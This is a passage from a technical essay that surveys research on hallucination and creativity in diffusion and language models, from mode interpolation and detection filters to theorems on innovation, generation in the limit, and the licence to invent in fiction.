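These figures are impressive for predictions of individual pictures, though the networks are small. The last row is relevant to larger generators, many of which use *attention*, which lets distant parts of a picture influence each other. The formula leaves attention out but still does much better than the copying formula, which reaches 0.48 on the same pictures. In many cases the network with attention seemed to form a coherent object from the mosaic, but how it does so remains unexplained.

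The same theory accounts for impossible pictures. The networks trained on FashionMNIST sometimes produced trousers with three legs and tops with three arms, and the formula produced them too, from the same noise. Late in generation the window is less than about five pixels wide, so one side of the picture can develop into a leg regardless of how many legs there are elsewhere. Locality therefore produces both the new combinations and the extra limbs, and knowing that a picture is a mosaic of patches isn't enough to determine which of the two it contains.

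### Whether locality is enough

Other work confirms that trained networks behave locally but disputes the reason. *Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization* (2024) measured how sensitive one output pixel was to each input pixel in a network trained on CIFAR-10, and found that nearby pixels mattered far more than distant ones. The survey *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that Lukoianov and colleagues showed this pattern can come from the images rather than the network's design. The best linear method of removing noise, which depends only on the average image and how pixels vary together, is local for natural photographs but not for faces aligned to the same position. Imperceptible changes to the training images also altered which pixels a network was sensitive to.

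In *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity*, Levine and Weiss (2026) argue that neither explanation is enough. They trained variants of the U-Net on the same 1,000 photographs of faces and generated images from the same starting noise. The standard version, with three pooling layers (which shrink the image so that each calculation covers more of it), produced fairly realistic new faces. With four layers it mostly copied training images, and with two it produced badly distorted faces. Reducing the number of channels blurred the faces, even though each calculation still covered the same area of the image.

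The data were identical each time, so they alone can't explain the difference, and the blurred faces show that the size of the window alone can't either. Levine and Weiss conclude that a model succeeds only if the biases of its design match the true distribution of images. This seems right, but it means that whether a model produces a new face or a distorted one depends on that distribution, which is outside both the network and its training set.

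### Pictures between the modes

Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024) propose a second explanation of impossible pictures, *mode interpolation*, in *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*. A mode is a region of high probability in the training distribution. They define a hallucination as an output outside the support of the true distribution, or in a region where that distribution's density is negligible.

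Aithal and colleagues' simplest experiment uses single numbers in place of pictures. The training data are 50,000 draws from an equal mixture of three Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions centred on 1, 2 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 0.05. A value of 1.5 is ten standard deviations from the nearest centre, so it practically never occurs. Yet when they drew 100 million samples from the trained model, some fell in the gaps between the distributions. Fewer did so with more training data, and moving the third centre from 3 to 4 made samples in the wider gap much rarer. In a second experiment, with 25 Gaussians in a square grid, the stray points lay between nearest neighbours, not along the diagonals.

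Aithal and colleagues attribute the stray samples to a neural network smoothing out an abrupt change in the true score halfway between two centres. Just to the left of 1.5, the true score pulls samples strongly towards 1, and just to the right, it pulls them strongly towards 2. The learned score pulls only weakly near the middle, so some samples stay there. When the researchers replaced the learned score with the true one, the stray samples disappeared.

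They then made a dataset of simple pictures with three columns. The first column can contain a triangle, the second a square and the third a pentagon, each with probability one half, so no picture has two of the same shape. About 5% of the trained model's pictures had two of the same shape. Inside the network, pictures with a square at the top and pictures with a square at the bottom formed separate groups, and the pictures with two squares lay between them. The model wasn't interpolating between pixels, because that would have given faint, overlapping shapes.

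Aithal and colleagues also trained a model on 5,000 photographs of hands against a white background. It produced sharp images of hands, some with six to eight fingers or with fingers missing. They consider this the same phenomenon. That is plausible, but nobody knows the true score for hands, so they could not repeat the test that confirmed it for the Gaussians.

### Why two triangles are a mistake

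A picture of two triangles is possible, but Aithal and colleagues count it as a hallucination because the program they wrote to make the training data never puts two triangles in one picture.

*Mitigating Diffusion Model Hallucinations with Dynamic Guidance* (Triaridis, Graikos and colleagues, 2025) uses this dataset and adds one with the opposite rule, in which each picture contains one to three copies of the same shape. Under that rule, two triangles are correct and a triangle beside a square is a hallucination.

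One could reply that the examples make the rule clear in each case. They certainly provide evidence. If thousands of pictures contain no repeated shape, the program that made them probably doesn't repeat shapes. But suppose that the designers had permitted all eight combinations of the three shapes and happened to leave the one with all three out of the training set. A model that produced it anyway would have generalised correctly. In the data, that missing combination would look just like the missing pair of triangles, and only the designers' rule makes one a success and the other an error. (The limits on what examples can settle are general and not peculiar to pictures.)

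Images of hands are judged against anatomy instead of the designers' rule, although some people are born with six fingers and an accurate portrait of them would show it. *Counting Hallucinations in Diffusion Models* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) defines a *counting hallucination* as a wrong number of objects or parts that does not occur in the training data. One example is a duplicate cup floating beside another cup. Two cups on a table would be unremarkable, so identifying the error requires knowledge about cups and gravity that a count does not provide.

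### Do global correlations mark the difference?

Extra limbs suggest a possible criterion for telling creative pictures from hallucinations. Each part of the three-legged trousers looks right, but the whole is wrong. In *Local Diffusion Models and Phases of Data Distributions*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026) speculate that creative pictures have the *global correlations* of real data, meaning the statistical connections between distant parts of a picture, and that hallucinations lack them.

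Hu and colleagues studied when generation depends on information from distant parts of a picture. They estimated how much the rest of the picture reveals about a pixel once its immediate surroundings are known. For handwritten digits, this was small when the picture was nearly clean or nearly pure noise, and it rose sharply in between. A network with a small window throughout generation produced no recognisable digits. When they switched to a network that covers the whole picture for the middle stretch only, the digits were as good as those from an ordinary model. When they instead used the small window for the middle stretch and the whole-picture network before and after it, many digits were unrecognisable.

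This is good evidence that long-range information matters at a particular stage. It doesn't test the proposal about creativity, because recognisable digits need not be creative and Hu and colleagues did not check which were new and which were copies. Levine and Weiss's four-layer network also shows that a wider view can lead to copying.

A deeper problem with the proposal is that "global correlations" means those of the desired data, and someone still has to say which data those are. In Aithal and colleagues' dataset the correct long-range pattern is that no shape repeats, while in Triaridis and colleagues' dataset it is that all shapes match. The first painter to put both eyes on the same side of a face broke a global correlation of all earlier portraits, so the criterion would reject the kind of change that Boden calls transformational.

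It can also accept errors. *Local Intrinsic Dimension Unveils Hallucinations in Diffusion Models* (Sobieski, Tivnan and colleagues, 2026) discusses models that reconstruct brain scans from low-dose X-rays and may produce false signs of disease. An invented haemorrhage could match real ones in every statistical respect, at both short and long range, and still be a fabrication because the patient doesn't have one.

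### What the filters would remove

Several groups have tried to detect or prevent impossible pictures without defining creativity. Their methods can work well, but a method that removes whatever is unusual would also remove wanted novelty, and few of the experiments can show whether this happens.

Aithal and colleagues' filter uses the estimate of the finished picture, $\hat{x}_0$, that a diffusion model makes at every step. For most pictures the estimate settles towards the end, but for hallucinations it keeps changing. The filter calculates the variance of $\hat{x}_0$ over a range of steps and discards pictures with high variance.

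| Dataset | Hallucinations removed | Correct outputs kept |
|---|---|---|
| Three Gaussians | 95% | 98% |
| Grid of 25 Gaussians | 96% | 95% |
| Shapes | 95% | 95% |
| Hands | 80% | 81% |

Averaged over the three artificial datasets, the filter removes roughly 95% of hallucinations and keeps 96% of correct pictures. These figures are slightly less impressive given how rare hallucinations are. If 1,000 pictures of shapes included 50 hallucinations, the filter would discard about 48 of the hallucinations and about 48 correct pictures.

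Triaridis and colleagues got far worse results when they tested the filter with a faster sampling method. Discarding the 10% of pictures with the highest variance removed 12% of the hallucinations in their own shapes dataset, 18% in the original one and 9% in pictures of hands. Discarding 10% at random would remove 10% on average. But Sobieski and colleagues found the filter highly effective on hands after choosing the best range of steps, so its performance seems to depend a great deal on the set-up.

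None of these tests shows how the filter affects new images that are valuable. The "correct outputs" are numbers near a known centre, permitted combinations of shapes, or ordinary hands. High variance indicates that the network had not settled on one alternative, which could also happen with a new combination that people would like.

Triaridis and colleagues point out that some interpolations are welcome. A hand with a skin tone between two in the training data is fine, but a hand between two finger positions may have the wrong number of fingers. Their method, *Dynamic Guidance*, needs a set of classes, which the user should choose so that mixtures between classes are errors. At each step, a classifier picks the class that the unfinished picture most resembles, and the method pushes the picture towards that class. This removed 74% of the hallucinations in their own shapes dataset, 73% in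 the original shapes dataset and 45% for hands.

The method can preserve wanted novelty because a person has specified in advance which mixtures are unwanted. With the classes "triangle", "square" and "pentagon", it would also suppress mixed pictures for a user who wanted them. In *Score-Control for Hallucination Reduction in Diffusion Models*, Bhosale, Devulapally and colleagues (2026) argue that it also reduces variety in photographs. They cite a recall of 0.23 on ImageNet, compared with 0.51 for their own method. Recall measures how much of the variety of real images a model covers. But they took the 0.23 figure from published results for a different underlying model, and Triaridis and colleagues report no significant loss of recall compared with their own baseline.

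*Score sharpening* counteracts the smoothness that Aithal and colleagues blame. In *Laplacian Score Sharpening for Mitigating Hallucination in Diffusion Models*, Chandran, Anumasa and Liu (2025) subtract a multiple of the score's second derivative, which is large mainly in the gaps between modes. This strengthens the pull away from those gaps. In the shapes dataset, hallucinated pictures fell from 6.0% to 2.1%, but the share of good pictures stayed at 92%. Blank pictures rose from 1.3% to 5.3%, so the method had in effect replaced wrong pictures with blank ones. Chandran and colleagues call the method destructive and consider it less suitable for open-ended work such as designing new proteins, where the uncertain regions are the ones to explore.

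An easier remedy is to change how the model samples. DDPM adds a little fresh noise at each step of generation, while the faster DDIM adds none. Both can use the same trained network. *Why DDIM Hallucinates More Than DDPM* (Ashiq, Arora and colleagues, 2026) shows that in a mixture of Gaussians, a sample first moves quickly to the line between the two nearest centres and then travels along it. The pulls toward the two centres cancel out at the midpoint and nearly cancel close to it, so generation can end before a DDIM sample there moves away. The noise in DDPM tends to push the sample out of this region. Adding a few noisy steps at the end of DDIM reduced the number of samples left between the centres.

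Ashiq and colleagues argue that smoothing can't be the only cause of trapping, because their proofs assume the exact score. They are right, but they also note that with the exact score both methods should produce the same distribution, so trapping must be very rare unless the score or the steps are imperfect. Smoothing probably still explains much of how often trapping happens in practice. The added noise moves samples out of the gaps whether or not the new pictures there were wanted.

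Sobieski and colleagues use *local intrinsic dimension*, roughly the number of independent ways a picture could change slightly and still be one the model can produce. A hand can vary in its pose or colour. If the number of fingers can also vary, the dimension is higher. In the researchers' tests, high values identified malformed hands better than the trajectory variance did. Steering generation towards lower values whenever the dimension exceeded a threshold reduced the share of malformed hands from 29.3% to 9.0%. For Stable Diffusion XL, a much larger model trained on varied images, the share fell only from 77.1% to 53.1%, in a small test with a prompt chosen because it often went wrong.

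Sobieski and colleagues describe the dimension as a proxy for creativity, with copies at the low end and hallucinations, where the model is "overly creative", at the high end. This would make the difference between good and bad departures a matter of degree. But their own results count against a single cut-off. They suggest that a correct hand in front of an elaborate background could have the same value as a six-fingered hand in front of a plain one, and they had to adjust the settings for each kind of picture from the larger model. A fixed threshold would therefore be likely to penalise valid but complicated pictures. Measures of variety fell slightly for hands, but they found that this was because there were fewer malformed hands, and that the correct ones were as varied as before.

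Bhosale and colleagues come closest to measuring whether a model can make fewer errors and still produce new pictures. Their method changes training so that the network learns a less smooth score. They tested it on pictures of chess positions, of which there are at least $10^{44}$, and used a chess program to sort the results into illegal positions, exact copies of training positions, and new legal positions. For one type of model, illegal positions fell from 11.7% to 9.3%, and the share of new legal positions rose. This shows that a model can make fewer errors without resorting to copying. It doesn't show that the new positions are valuable, because a legal position need not be interesting.

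The rules of chess made this measurement possible because they apply even to positions nobody has seen. Bhosale and colleagues used a similar automatic check on pictures of playing cards to improve the model. In each round they generated 15,000 pictures, added only the valid ones to the training set and retrained the model from scratch. By the sixth round, the error rate had fallen from 8.0% to 1.1%. No such rules exist for photographs in general. Triaridis and colleagues say that hallucinations across the classes, objects and scenes of ImageNet are nearly impossible to define precisely, let alone detect.

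## What examples alone can settle

Training pictures without repeated shapes don't settle whether a repeat would be an error. Theorists have studied the general problem of what can be learned from correct examples alone about outputs not among them. The answers depend heavily on what one assumes about the correct outputs missing from the examples. Under one set of assumptions, nearly everything new that a model produces is false, while under another, a program can keep producing new, correct outputs forever, although nobody with the same examples could confirm that it does.

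### Facts that follow no rule

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala study *arbitrary* facts, such as birthdays, which nobody can work out from other facts. Their main example is what somebody ate for lunch, and where, when and why. They assume conditions that are as favourable as possible, in which every training document is true and states at most one such fact, and the documents are independent draws from an unchanging distribution $p$.

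Their theorem concerns *calibrated* models. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she gives a 30% chance of rain. Similarly, a model that generates statements is calibrated if, among all the statements to which it gives a particular probability, the average probability under $p$ equals that number. A perfect copy of $p$ meets this condition, but so does a model that gives every possible statement the same probability, so calibration alone doesn't make a model useful. Training a model to predict text tends to make it calibrated, because correcting miscalibration also improves its predictions.

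How often a calibrated model must err depends on the *missing mass*, the probability that a new document would state a fact absent from the training data. We can't observe this directly, but we can approximate it with the Good–Turing estimate, $\widehat{MF}$, which is the share of training documents whose fact appears exactly once. This is a good estimate because if we remove a random training document and treat it as new, its fact is missing from the rest exactly when no other training document states it.

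Suppose that a million posts describe lunches and that 300,000 of them state a fact found in no other post. About 30% of future posts would then describe a lunch that is not in the data, so a calibrated model has to give unseen lunches roughly 30% of its probability. It can't tell the true ones from the false ones, and there are vastly more false ones, so nearly all of that 30% goes to falsehoods. The simplest version of the theorem states that, with a probability of at least 99%,

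$$\text{hallucination rate} \;\ge\; \widehat{MF} - \text{miscalibration} - \frac{300\,|\text{facts}|}{|\text{falsehoods}|} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of training documents. For a million posts, the last term is 0.007. If the model is calibrated and falsehoods greatly outnumber facts, it must therefore err at least 29% of the time.

The theorem does not explain the false references in PNAS. Most published papers appear several times in a large text collection, for example in other papers' reference lists and on their authors' web pages. Since few appear only once, Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason why a model must invent references. They suggest that models may have too little capacity to store them all. Kalai and colleagues later put much of the blame on grading that rewards guesses. There is also no statistical reason for errors on *systematic* facts, such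 as sums, since a model can learn the rule that determines them.

### Anything new is probably false, if nothing hints at what is true

Developers could try to avoid the theorem by making a model uncalibrated. Kalai and Vempala note that developers already do something like this by training models further after their initial training, which reduces hallucination and worsens calibration. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, study the limits of this approach. They prove that, under two assumptions, a model can be relied on to avoid falsehoods only if it never produces anything outside its training data.

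They imagine a finite set of possible statements and many possible worlds, each with its own set of true statements. The training data consist of true statements from one of these worlds, but they don't reveal which world it is. Let $U$ be the set of statements that the training data do not contain, $H$ the set of false statements, and $g$ the model's distribution, so that $g(H)$ is the probability that its next output is false. The assumptions are:

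- *Sparsity*: no world has more than $K$ true statements.
- *Regular facts*: given the training data, every unseen statement has the same probability of being true.

Das and Srivastava use *innovation* to mean giving some probability to unseen statements, $g(U) > 0$. By their theorem, a model that innovates has at least a $1 - K/|U|$ chance of also giving some probability to falsehoods.

To prove this, let $q$ be the probability that any given unseen statement is true. The expected number of true unseen statements is $q\,|U|$, which can't exceed $K$, so $q \le K/|U|$. Any unseen statement that the model might produce is therefore false with probability at least $1 - K/|U|$, and if it is false, the model gives some probability to a falsehood.

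The same reasoning shows how often the model errs. Each unseen statement is false with a probability of at least $1 - K/|U|$, so on average over the worlds that fit the training data,

$$\mathbb{E}[g(H)] \;\ge\; g(U)\left(1 - \frac{K}{|U|}\right).$$

Suppose there are at most 1,000 true statements and a million unseen ones, and the model assigns 10% of its probability to unseen statements. An unseen statement then has at most a one in a thousand chance of being true, so the expected error rate is at least $10\% \times 0.999 = 9.99\%$. A related bound in the paper implies that, with 95% probability, the error rate is at least 9.8%.

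No strategy for choosing among the unseen statements helps. If the model spreads its 10% evenly over all million, at most 1,000 of them can be true, so at least 9.99% must go to falsehoods. If it puts the whole 10% on a single statement, there is a 99.9% chance that all of it goes to a falsehood. More training data helps only if it makes the model innovate less. Under the same two assumptions, Kalai and Vempala's bound gives no guarantee once the training set has about $|U|/K$ documents, which is only 1,000 in this example. Das and Srivastava remove this limitation.

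### What the assumption leaves out

The proof is so short because its conclusion follows almost directly from the regular facts assumption. This assumption effectively means that the examples contain no information about which unseen statements are true. If that were so, a mathematician could not extrapolate from them any better than a model could.

In most subjects, examples can show that some unseen statements are much more likely to be true than others. Someone who has seen enough sums, for instance, can work out that 48,213 + 7,964 = 56,177 without having seen that one, and can rule out every other answer.

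Das and Srivastava also give a relaxed version, which takes over an idea of Kalai and Vempala's. An unseen statement may now be up to $r$ times as likely to be true as the average one. The bound becomes

$$\mathbb{E}[g(H)] \;\ge\; g(U)\left(1 - \frac{rK}{|U|}\right).$$

With the same numbers as before, it weakens as follows:

| $r$ | Highest possible probability that an unseen statement is true | Expected error rate is at least |
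|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 9.99% |
| 10 | 1% | 9.9% |
| 100 | 10% | 9% |
| 500 | 50% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 0% |

At $r = 1{,}000$, the data can make an unseen statement certain, just as an unseen sum is certain to someone who has learned to add, and the bound no longer rules anything out. Kalai and Vempala similarly note that if many people eat predictable lunches, $r$ becomes too large for the bound to be useful, and a model that learns their habits may hallucinate less.

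The innovation theorem therefore shows only that new statements are nearly always false when the examples give no hint of which ones are true. It doesn't rule out creative extrapolation. This partly separates the two cases from July 2026. Whether a particular paper exists is an arbitrary fact, so a reference that a model produces without having seen it is almost certainly invented. Whether Alpöge's map has a constant determinant follows from the rules of algebra, which a model can learn. A reader could reasonably distrust any new claim whose truth doesn't follow from something the model could have learned. But this test only sorts claims by subject, so it can't distinguish a faulty proof from a sound one, since both are about systematic matters.

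The framework also counts every statement outside the support of the training distribution as false. So a model trained on Wikipedia would count as hallucinating if it stated a correct theorem that no encyclopedia would contain.

Das and Srivastava ran a small experiment in which their assumptions probably do not hold. They trained *n-gram* models, which choose each word based only on the previous few, on 2,350 customer reviews. Then they compared the share of outputs that were new with the share that did not pass for a review, according to a human judge and four language models. The two rates were close for every *n-gram* model. This is weak evidence about current systems, because a program that uses at most six previous words has learned very little structure to extrapolate from. They say it is unclear whether the relationship holds for modern language models, and that feedback on a model's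 outputs may reduce hallucination while innovation continues.

### Generating without knowing the rule

Another line of work starts from a list of possible rules instead of an assumption about unseen statements. It goes back to Mark Gold, who asked in 1967 whether a learner can identify a language from examples. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) changed the task from identifying the language to producing more of it, and reached a very different answer.

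A *language* here is any infinite set of strings, such as all grammatical sentences or all true statements. An opponent, whom the literature calls the adversary, secretly chooses a target language $T$ from a list of candidates $L_1, L_2, L_3, \dots$, which may be infinite. The adversary then shows strings from $T$ one at a time, in any order, so long as every string in $T$ appears eventually. The learner knows the list but never sees an incorrect example and never finds out whether its answers were right. There are two tasks it might have:

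- *Identification in the limit*: after each example, guess which candidate is $T$. The learner succeeds if, from some point on, it always guesses correctly.
- *Generation in the limit*: after each example, produce a string that has not appeared yet. The learner succeeds if, from some point on, every string it produces belongs to $T$.

Gold proved that identification is impossible even for some very simple collections of languages, and Dana Angluin showed in 1980 that it is possible only for a narrow class of collections. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that generation is possible for every countable collection.

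One of their examples shows why generation is easier. Suppose the target is either all strings or all strings of even length, and every example so far has had even length. No number of such examples can settle which it is, since the next one could have odd length. But a generator can still produce a valid new string, because any string of even length belongs to both sets.

The general method extends this idea of staying where the remaining candidates agree. A candidate is *consistent* if it contains every example so far. After $t$ examples, the generator searches the first $t$ candidates for those that are consistent and lie inside every consistent candidate earlier in the list. It then produces a new string from the last of these.

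To see why this works, consider the candidates that come before $T$ in the list. If one of them lacks some string of $T$, it drops out when that string appears. After a finite time, the only earlier candidates left are those that contain the whole of $T$, so $T$ itself passes the test. From then on, any later candidate that passes must lie inside $T$, and so must the strings that the generator takes from it. (A computer can't always check whether one infinite set lies inside another, but Kleinberg and Mullainathan show that it is enough to ask whether particular strings belong to particular candidates.)

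This guarantee has a serious limitation for anyone who wants to rely on the outputs. The generator makes errors before it reaches that point, there may be no way to predict how long that will take, and it gets no signal when it has done so.

### Certifying the outputs is harder than producing them

*(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) adds a detector to this game. The detector receives the same examples of $T$ and can also check whether a particular model would produce a given string. Let $G$ be the set of strings the model would produce. After each example, the detector reports whether $G$ contains anything outside $T$, and it succeeds if its reports are correct from some point on.

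They illustrate the definition with multiples. Let $L_i$ be the set of all positive multiples of $i$, and let the target be $L_2$, the even numbers. A model that produces the multiples of 4 makes no errors, but one that produces the multiples of 3 makes errors such as 3, which is not even.

Karbasi and colleagues add that no detector can succeed on this collection, but this seems to be a slip, and it doesn't affect their theorems. The smallest number in $L_i$ is $i$, so a detector can assume that the target consists of the multiples of the smallest example so far. This assumption becomes correct as soon as $i$ appears. The detector can then check the model's outputs one by one for a number that is not a multiple of $i$.

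Their main theorem is that detection is possible for a collection exactly when identification is. One half of the proof works like the example of the multiples. If a learner can identify the target, its guesses eventually settle on the right language. A detector can then compare more and more strings of $G$ with that language, and it reaches any error in $G$ after a finite time.

For the other half, suppose that a detector works. A learner can use it to identify the target as follows:

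1. After $t$ examples, list the consistent languages among the first $t$ candidates.
2. Treat each one as if it were the output of a model, and run the detector on it.
3. Guess the first one in which the detector finds no errors.

A wrong candidate that lacks some string of $T$ eventually becomes inconsistent. A wrong candidate that contains all of $T$ and more eventually fails the detector's test. The first candidate that is never ruled out in either way is $T$.

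An example from Kleinberg and Mullainathan shows how generation differs. The candidates are all the infinite sequences of whole numbers with a constant gap, such as 3, 7, 11 and so on. Some start at some number and go up for ever, and others extend for ever in both directions. Generation is easy once there are two different examples, because a generator can add the difference between any two to the largest one so far. The result belongs to the target sequence because the difference is a multiple of the gap, and it is new because it is larger than every example.

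Detection is impossible for this collection, and adapting their argument gives a direct proof. Suppose that a model produces every whole number, positive and negative. The adversary shows 0, 1, 2 and so on. If this continued forever, the target could be the numbers from 0 upwards, which would make the model's −1 an error, so a successful detector must eventually report an error. When it does, the adversary shows −1 and resumes counting upwards. The target could now be the numbers from −1 upwards, so the detector must eventually report an error again, after which the adversary shows −2, and so on. Every whole number eventually appears, so the target is the set of all whole numbers and the model never errs, yet the detector reports errors infinitely often.

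A generator for this collection is right from the second example onwards, while a detector can't confirm that a model is free of errors even with unlimited examples and computing power. Detection is harder because it requires knowing where the target ends, whereas the generator only has to find some part of the target that is safe to use. This is a strong reason to doubt that correct examples alone could provide a general criterion for valid departures.

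The theorem concerns a verdict on everything a model could ever produce. For a single output, a trivial method always gives the right verdict in the end. It rejects the output until it appears among the examples, as every valid string in this game eventually does. But the method is useless for finding creative extrapolations, because it rejects each one until somebody else has supplied it.

### What labelled errors add

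Detection becomes possible for every such list of candidates if the detector also receives errors labeled as errors. Karbasi and colleagues now have the adversary go through all possible strings, valid and invalid, and label each one correctly. The detector reports an error if the model would produce any string that has already appeared with the label "invalid", and otherwise reports none. If the model makes no errors, the detector is right at every step. If the model would produce an invalid string, that string appears with its label after a finite number of steps, and the detector is right from then on.

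Karbasi and colleagues take this as theoretical support for training models on human feedback. That seems fair, but the theorem assumes that every string eventually gets a correct label, including strings nobody has thought of before. A database search can provide those labels for references, and a proof checker can provide them for many mathematical arguments, but a new claim about the ageing brain may need years of experiments. The detector relies on judgements the labeller has already made, so it doesn't solve the problem of judging a new statement. Its reports that a model is free of errors also remain provisional, because the next label could always reveal one.

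Feedback can also help the generator. *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (Charikar and Pabbaraju, 2024) studies a model in which the generator may ask at each step whether one string of its choice belongs to the target. With these questions, a fixed number of examples is enough to guarantee correct generation for every target in some collections where no fixed number would otherwise be enough.

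### How much a careful generator leaves out

Kleinberg and Mullainathan's generator avoids errors by moving to smaller and smaller candidates, so it may produce only a small part of the target. They compare this to *mode collapse*, in which a generative model produces only a few kinds of output, and ask whether every generator that stops making errors must be limited in this way.

Examples alone are not always enough if the generator has to cover the whole target. Charikar and Pabbaraju call a generator *exhaustive* if, from some point on, it makes no errors and would cover the whole target even if we stopped showing it examples, counting its earlier outputs and the examples already shown. They construct a collection of languages for which no generator can do this, even though a machine with a fixed, finite memory can recognise each language in it. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024),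 published at about the same time, reached similar conclusions with a stricter definition of breadth.

Covering a large share of the target is easier. Jon Kleinberg and Fan Wei measured breadth by putting the target's strings in a fixed order and finding what share of the first $n$ the generator ever produces as $n$ grows. By this measure, a generator that eventually stops making errors can always cover at least half of the target. It can't guarantee more, because the adversary can show every second string before the generator produces it, and repeated examples don't count.

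However, an average can hide large gaps. Suppose a generator produces every positive whole number except those from $2^k$ to $2^k + k$, for every $k$. The share it covers tends to 100%, but the gaps grow without limit. Kleinberg and Wei (2026), in *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation*, ask whether a generator can cover a fair share of every large region. Their motivation is that language models represent similar texts by nearby points, so an empty region could be a whole topic or style that the generator misses. They prove that for some collections, every generator that eventually stops making errors must leave arbitrarily large regions almost empty.

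Their later paper, *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (2026), gives a formula for the best possible coverage of each target when the strings lie along a line. This coverage can take any value from zero to one half, and a single generator achieves the best value for all the targets at once. The paper also shows that in two or more dimensions, a generator that does as well as possible for one target may have to do worse for another, so its designer must decide which targets matter more.

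### Allowing a few errors

All of these generators must eventually stop making errors. *Generating in the Limit with Infinitely Many Hallucinations* (Strauss, Butoi and Cotterell, 2026) allows errors to continue forever, provided their share of the output tends to zero. It also allows the adversary to withhold part of the target permanently, which is closer to real training data, since no collection of texts contains every truth.

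Measured along a fixed ordering of the target, let the share that the examples reveal be at least $\alpha$ and at most $\beta$ in the long run. The best earlier guarantee for a generator that eventually stops making errors was to cover a share of $\alpha/2$. With a vanishing rate of errors, Strauss and colleagues guarantee

$$\max\left(1 - \beta,\ \frac{\alpha}{3}\right).$$

If the examples reveal a tenth of the target, so that $\alpha = \beta = 0.1$, this is 90% instead of 5%.

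Their generator produces safe outputs at most steps and explores at a few, for example at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. When it explores, it produces the next unused string from a list of all possible strings, valid or not. Every valid string that the adversary withholds eventually comes up, which accounts for the $1 - \beta$. Only 19 of the first million steps are exploratory, so the error rate from exploration tends to zero.

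The gain depends on how much the examples leave out. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are equal, the new guarantee is better than the old one only when the examples reveal less than two thirds of the target. If they reveal all of it, no generator that has to avoid repeats can guarantee more than half. But if a fixed share of the outputs, however small, may repeat earlier examples, a generator can cover the entire target while its error rate tends to zero.

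This result is probably the closest the theory comes to a case for tolerating fabrication. A generator that takes no risks may never reach most of what the examples leave out. But nothing in the examples shows which of the exploratory strings are valid, so someone who wanted to use the withheld truths would still have to check them. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) shows that tolerating errors has limits too. It considers collections too large to arrange in a list. For some of these, a generator can succeed only if it is allowed to keep making errors at a rate that tends to zero. For others, the adversary can choose a target and an order of examples such that the generator never produces a valid string.

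The exploring generator is also extremely slow. If it explores only at powers of two, its hundredth exploratory string comes at step $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, yet it still gets full credit for coverage. *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation* (Ganju, McVoy and colleagues, 2026) counts a string only if it appears before a deadline that depends on its place in the ordering. Deadlines strengthen the case for allowing errors. For some collections, a generator that eventually stops making errors can't guarantee any fixed share of the target on time, however generous the deadlines. A generator whose error rate tends to zero can guarantee half of the target on time if the deadlines grow faster than linearly with a string's place. But it loses this guarantee if its errors become rare too quickly. For example, if the $i$-th string is due by step $i^2$, the share of errors up to step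 $t$ can't shrink faster than $1/\sqrt{t}$.

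## Permission to invent, and whether imaginative models fabricate more

A generator that explores beyond its examples will make mistakes, but they do less harm if nobody takes them for facts. The made-up bookshop is harmless in a short story but is a fabrication in a reply to a tourist. An unsupported claim that a researcher labels as a hypothesis is a proposal for someone to test. These cases differ in their *licence*, the permission that a task or setting gives to say things that no source supports.

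Permission to invent has a practical advantage over value as a criterion because people can often tell whether a setting allows invention before they know whether a claim is correct.

### Assertion and fiction

In *The Logical Status of Fictional Discourse* (1975), John Searle distinguished fiction from assertion by the speaker's commitments. Someone who asserts something is committed to its truth, should be able to give evidence for it, and should believe it. A novelist only pretends to assert, and conventions that readers understand suspend these commitments. Searle also held that nothing in the wording of a text identifies it as fiction, because that depends on the author's intention. It is unclear whether a language model has such intentions, but one can look at what the user asked for and how the answer presents its claims.

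Permission to write fiction has limits. David Lewis, in *Truth in Fiction* (1978), treats "Holmes lives in Baker Street" as short for "in the stories, Holmes lives in Baker Street". More is true in the stories than Arthur Conan Doyle wrote down. For example, Holmes lives nearer to Paddington Station than to Waterloo Station, because Baker Street is nearer to Paddington. Roughly, Lewis counts as true in a story whatever would be true if the story were told as known fact, in a world otherwise as similar as possible to ours (or to the world its first readers believed in). A model that continues the stories may therefore invent a client, but it would be a mistake to put Baker Street beside Waterloo, unless the user wanted a different London.

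*The Promethean Dilemma of AI at the Intersection of Hallucination and Creativity*, in Communications of the ACM, applies a similar idea to prompts. A request for a list of capitals has a source of truth, unlike a request for a poem. A program can be inventive but still has to pass its tests. The response to "Draw like Dürer" is harder to judge. A picture in some other style would be a hallucination and an exact copy of a Dürer would not, but the user probably wants something between the two, and there is no exact test for that.

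In *LLMs Got Rhythm?* (2026), models writing Greek verse had to satisfy an automatic check of the poem's sounds, and they sometimes made up words when ordinary ones didn't fit. One was θάρραμα, apparently a blend of the words for courage (θάρρος) and dawn (χάραμα). The paper describes it as a possible poetic neologism, but it would be an error in a dictionary.

In *“Hallucinating” AIs Sound Creative, but Let's Not Celebrate Being Wrong*, Bown objects to a claim by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that hallucinations are a good thing because GPT's strength lies in its creativity. Bown replies that people manage to be creative without getting their facts wrong, since they can let their ideas run freely without mistaking them for facts. Creative work requires evaluating ideas as well as generating them, though in brainstorming the evaluation comes later.

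Bown was writing about GPT-4, and his remark that language models never check anything against the world applies less now that many of them search the web and run code. But his main point still holds. A model could invent freely in stories and answer factual questions accurately, so its inventiveness in stories does not excuse its factual errors.

### What a licence leaves open

Permission to invent determines whether an output deceives anyone, but not whether it is any good. Suppose Alpöge had posted ten maps, each labelled "possible counterexample", and only one worked. All ten labels would have been honest, but none would have helped anyone find the one that worked. When nobody can yet test a research idea, an honest label may be the most a reader can get.

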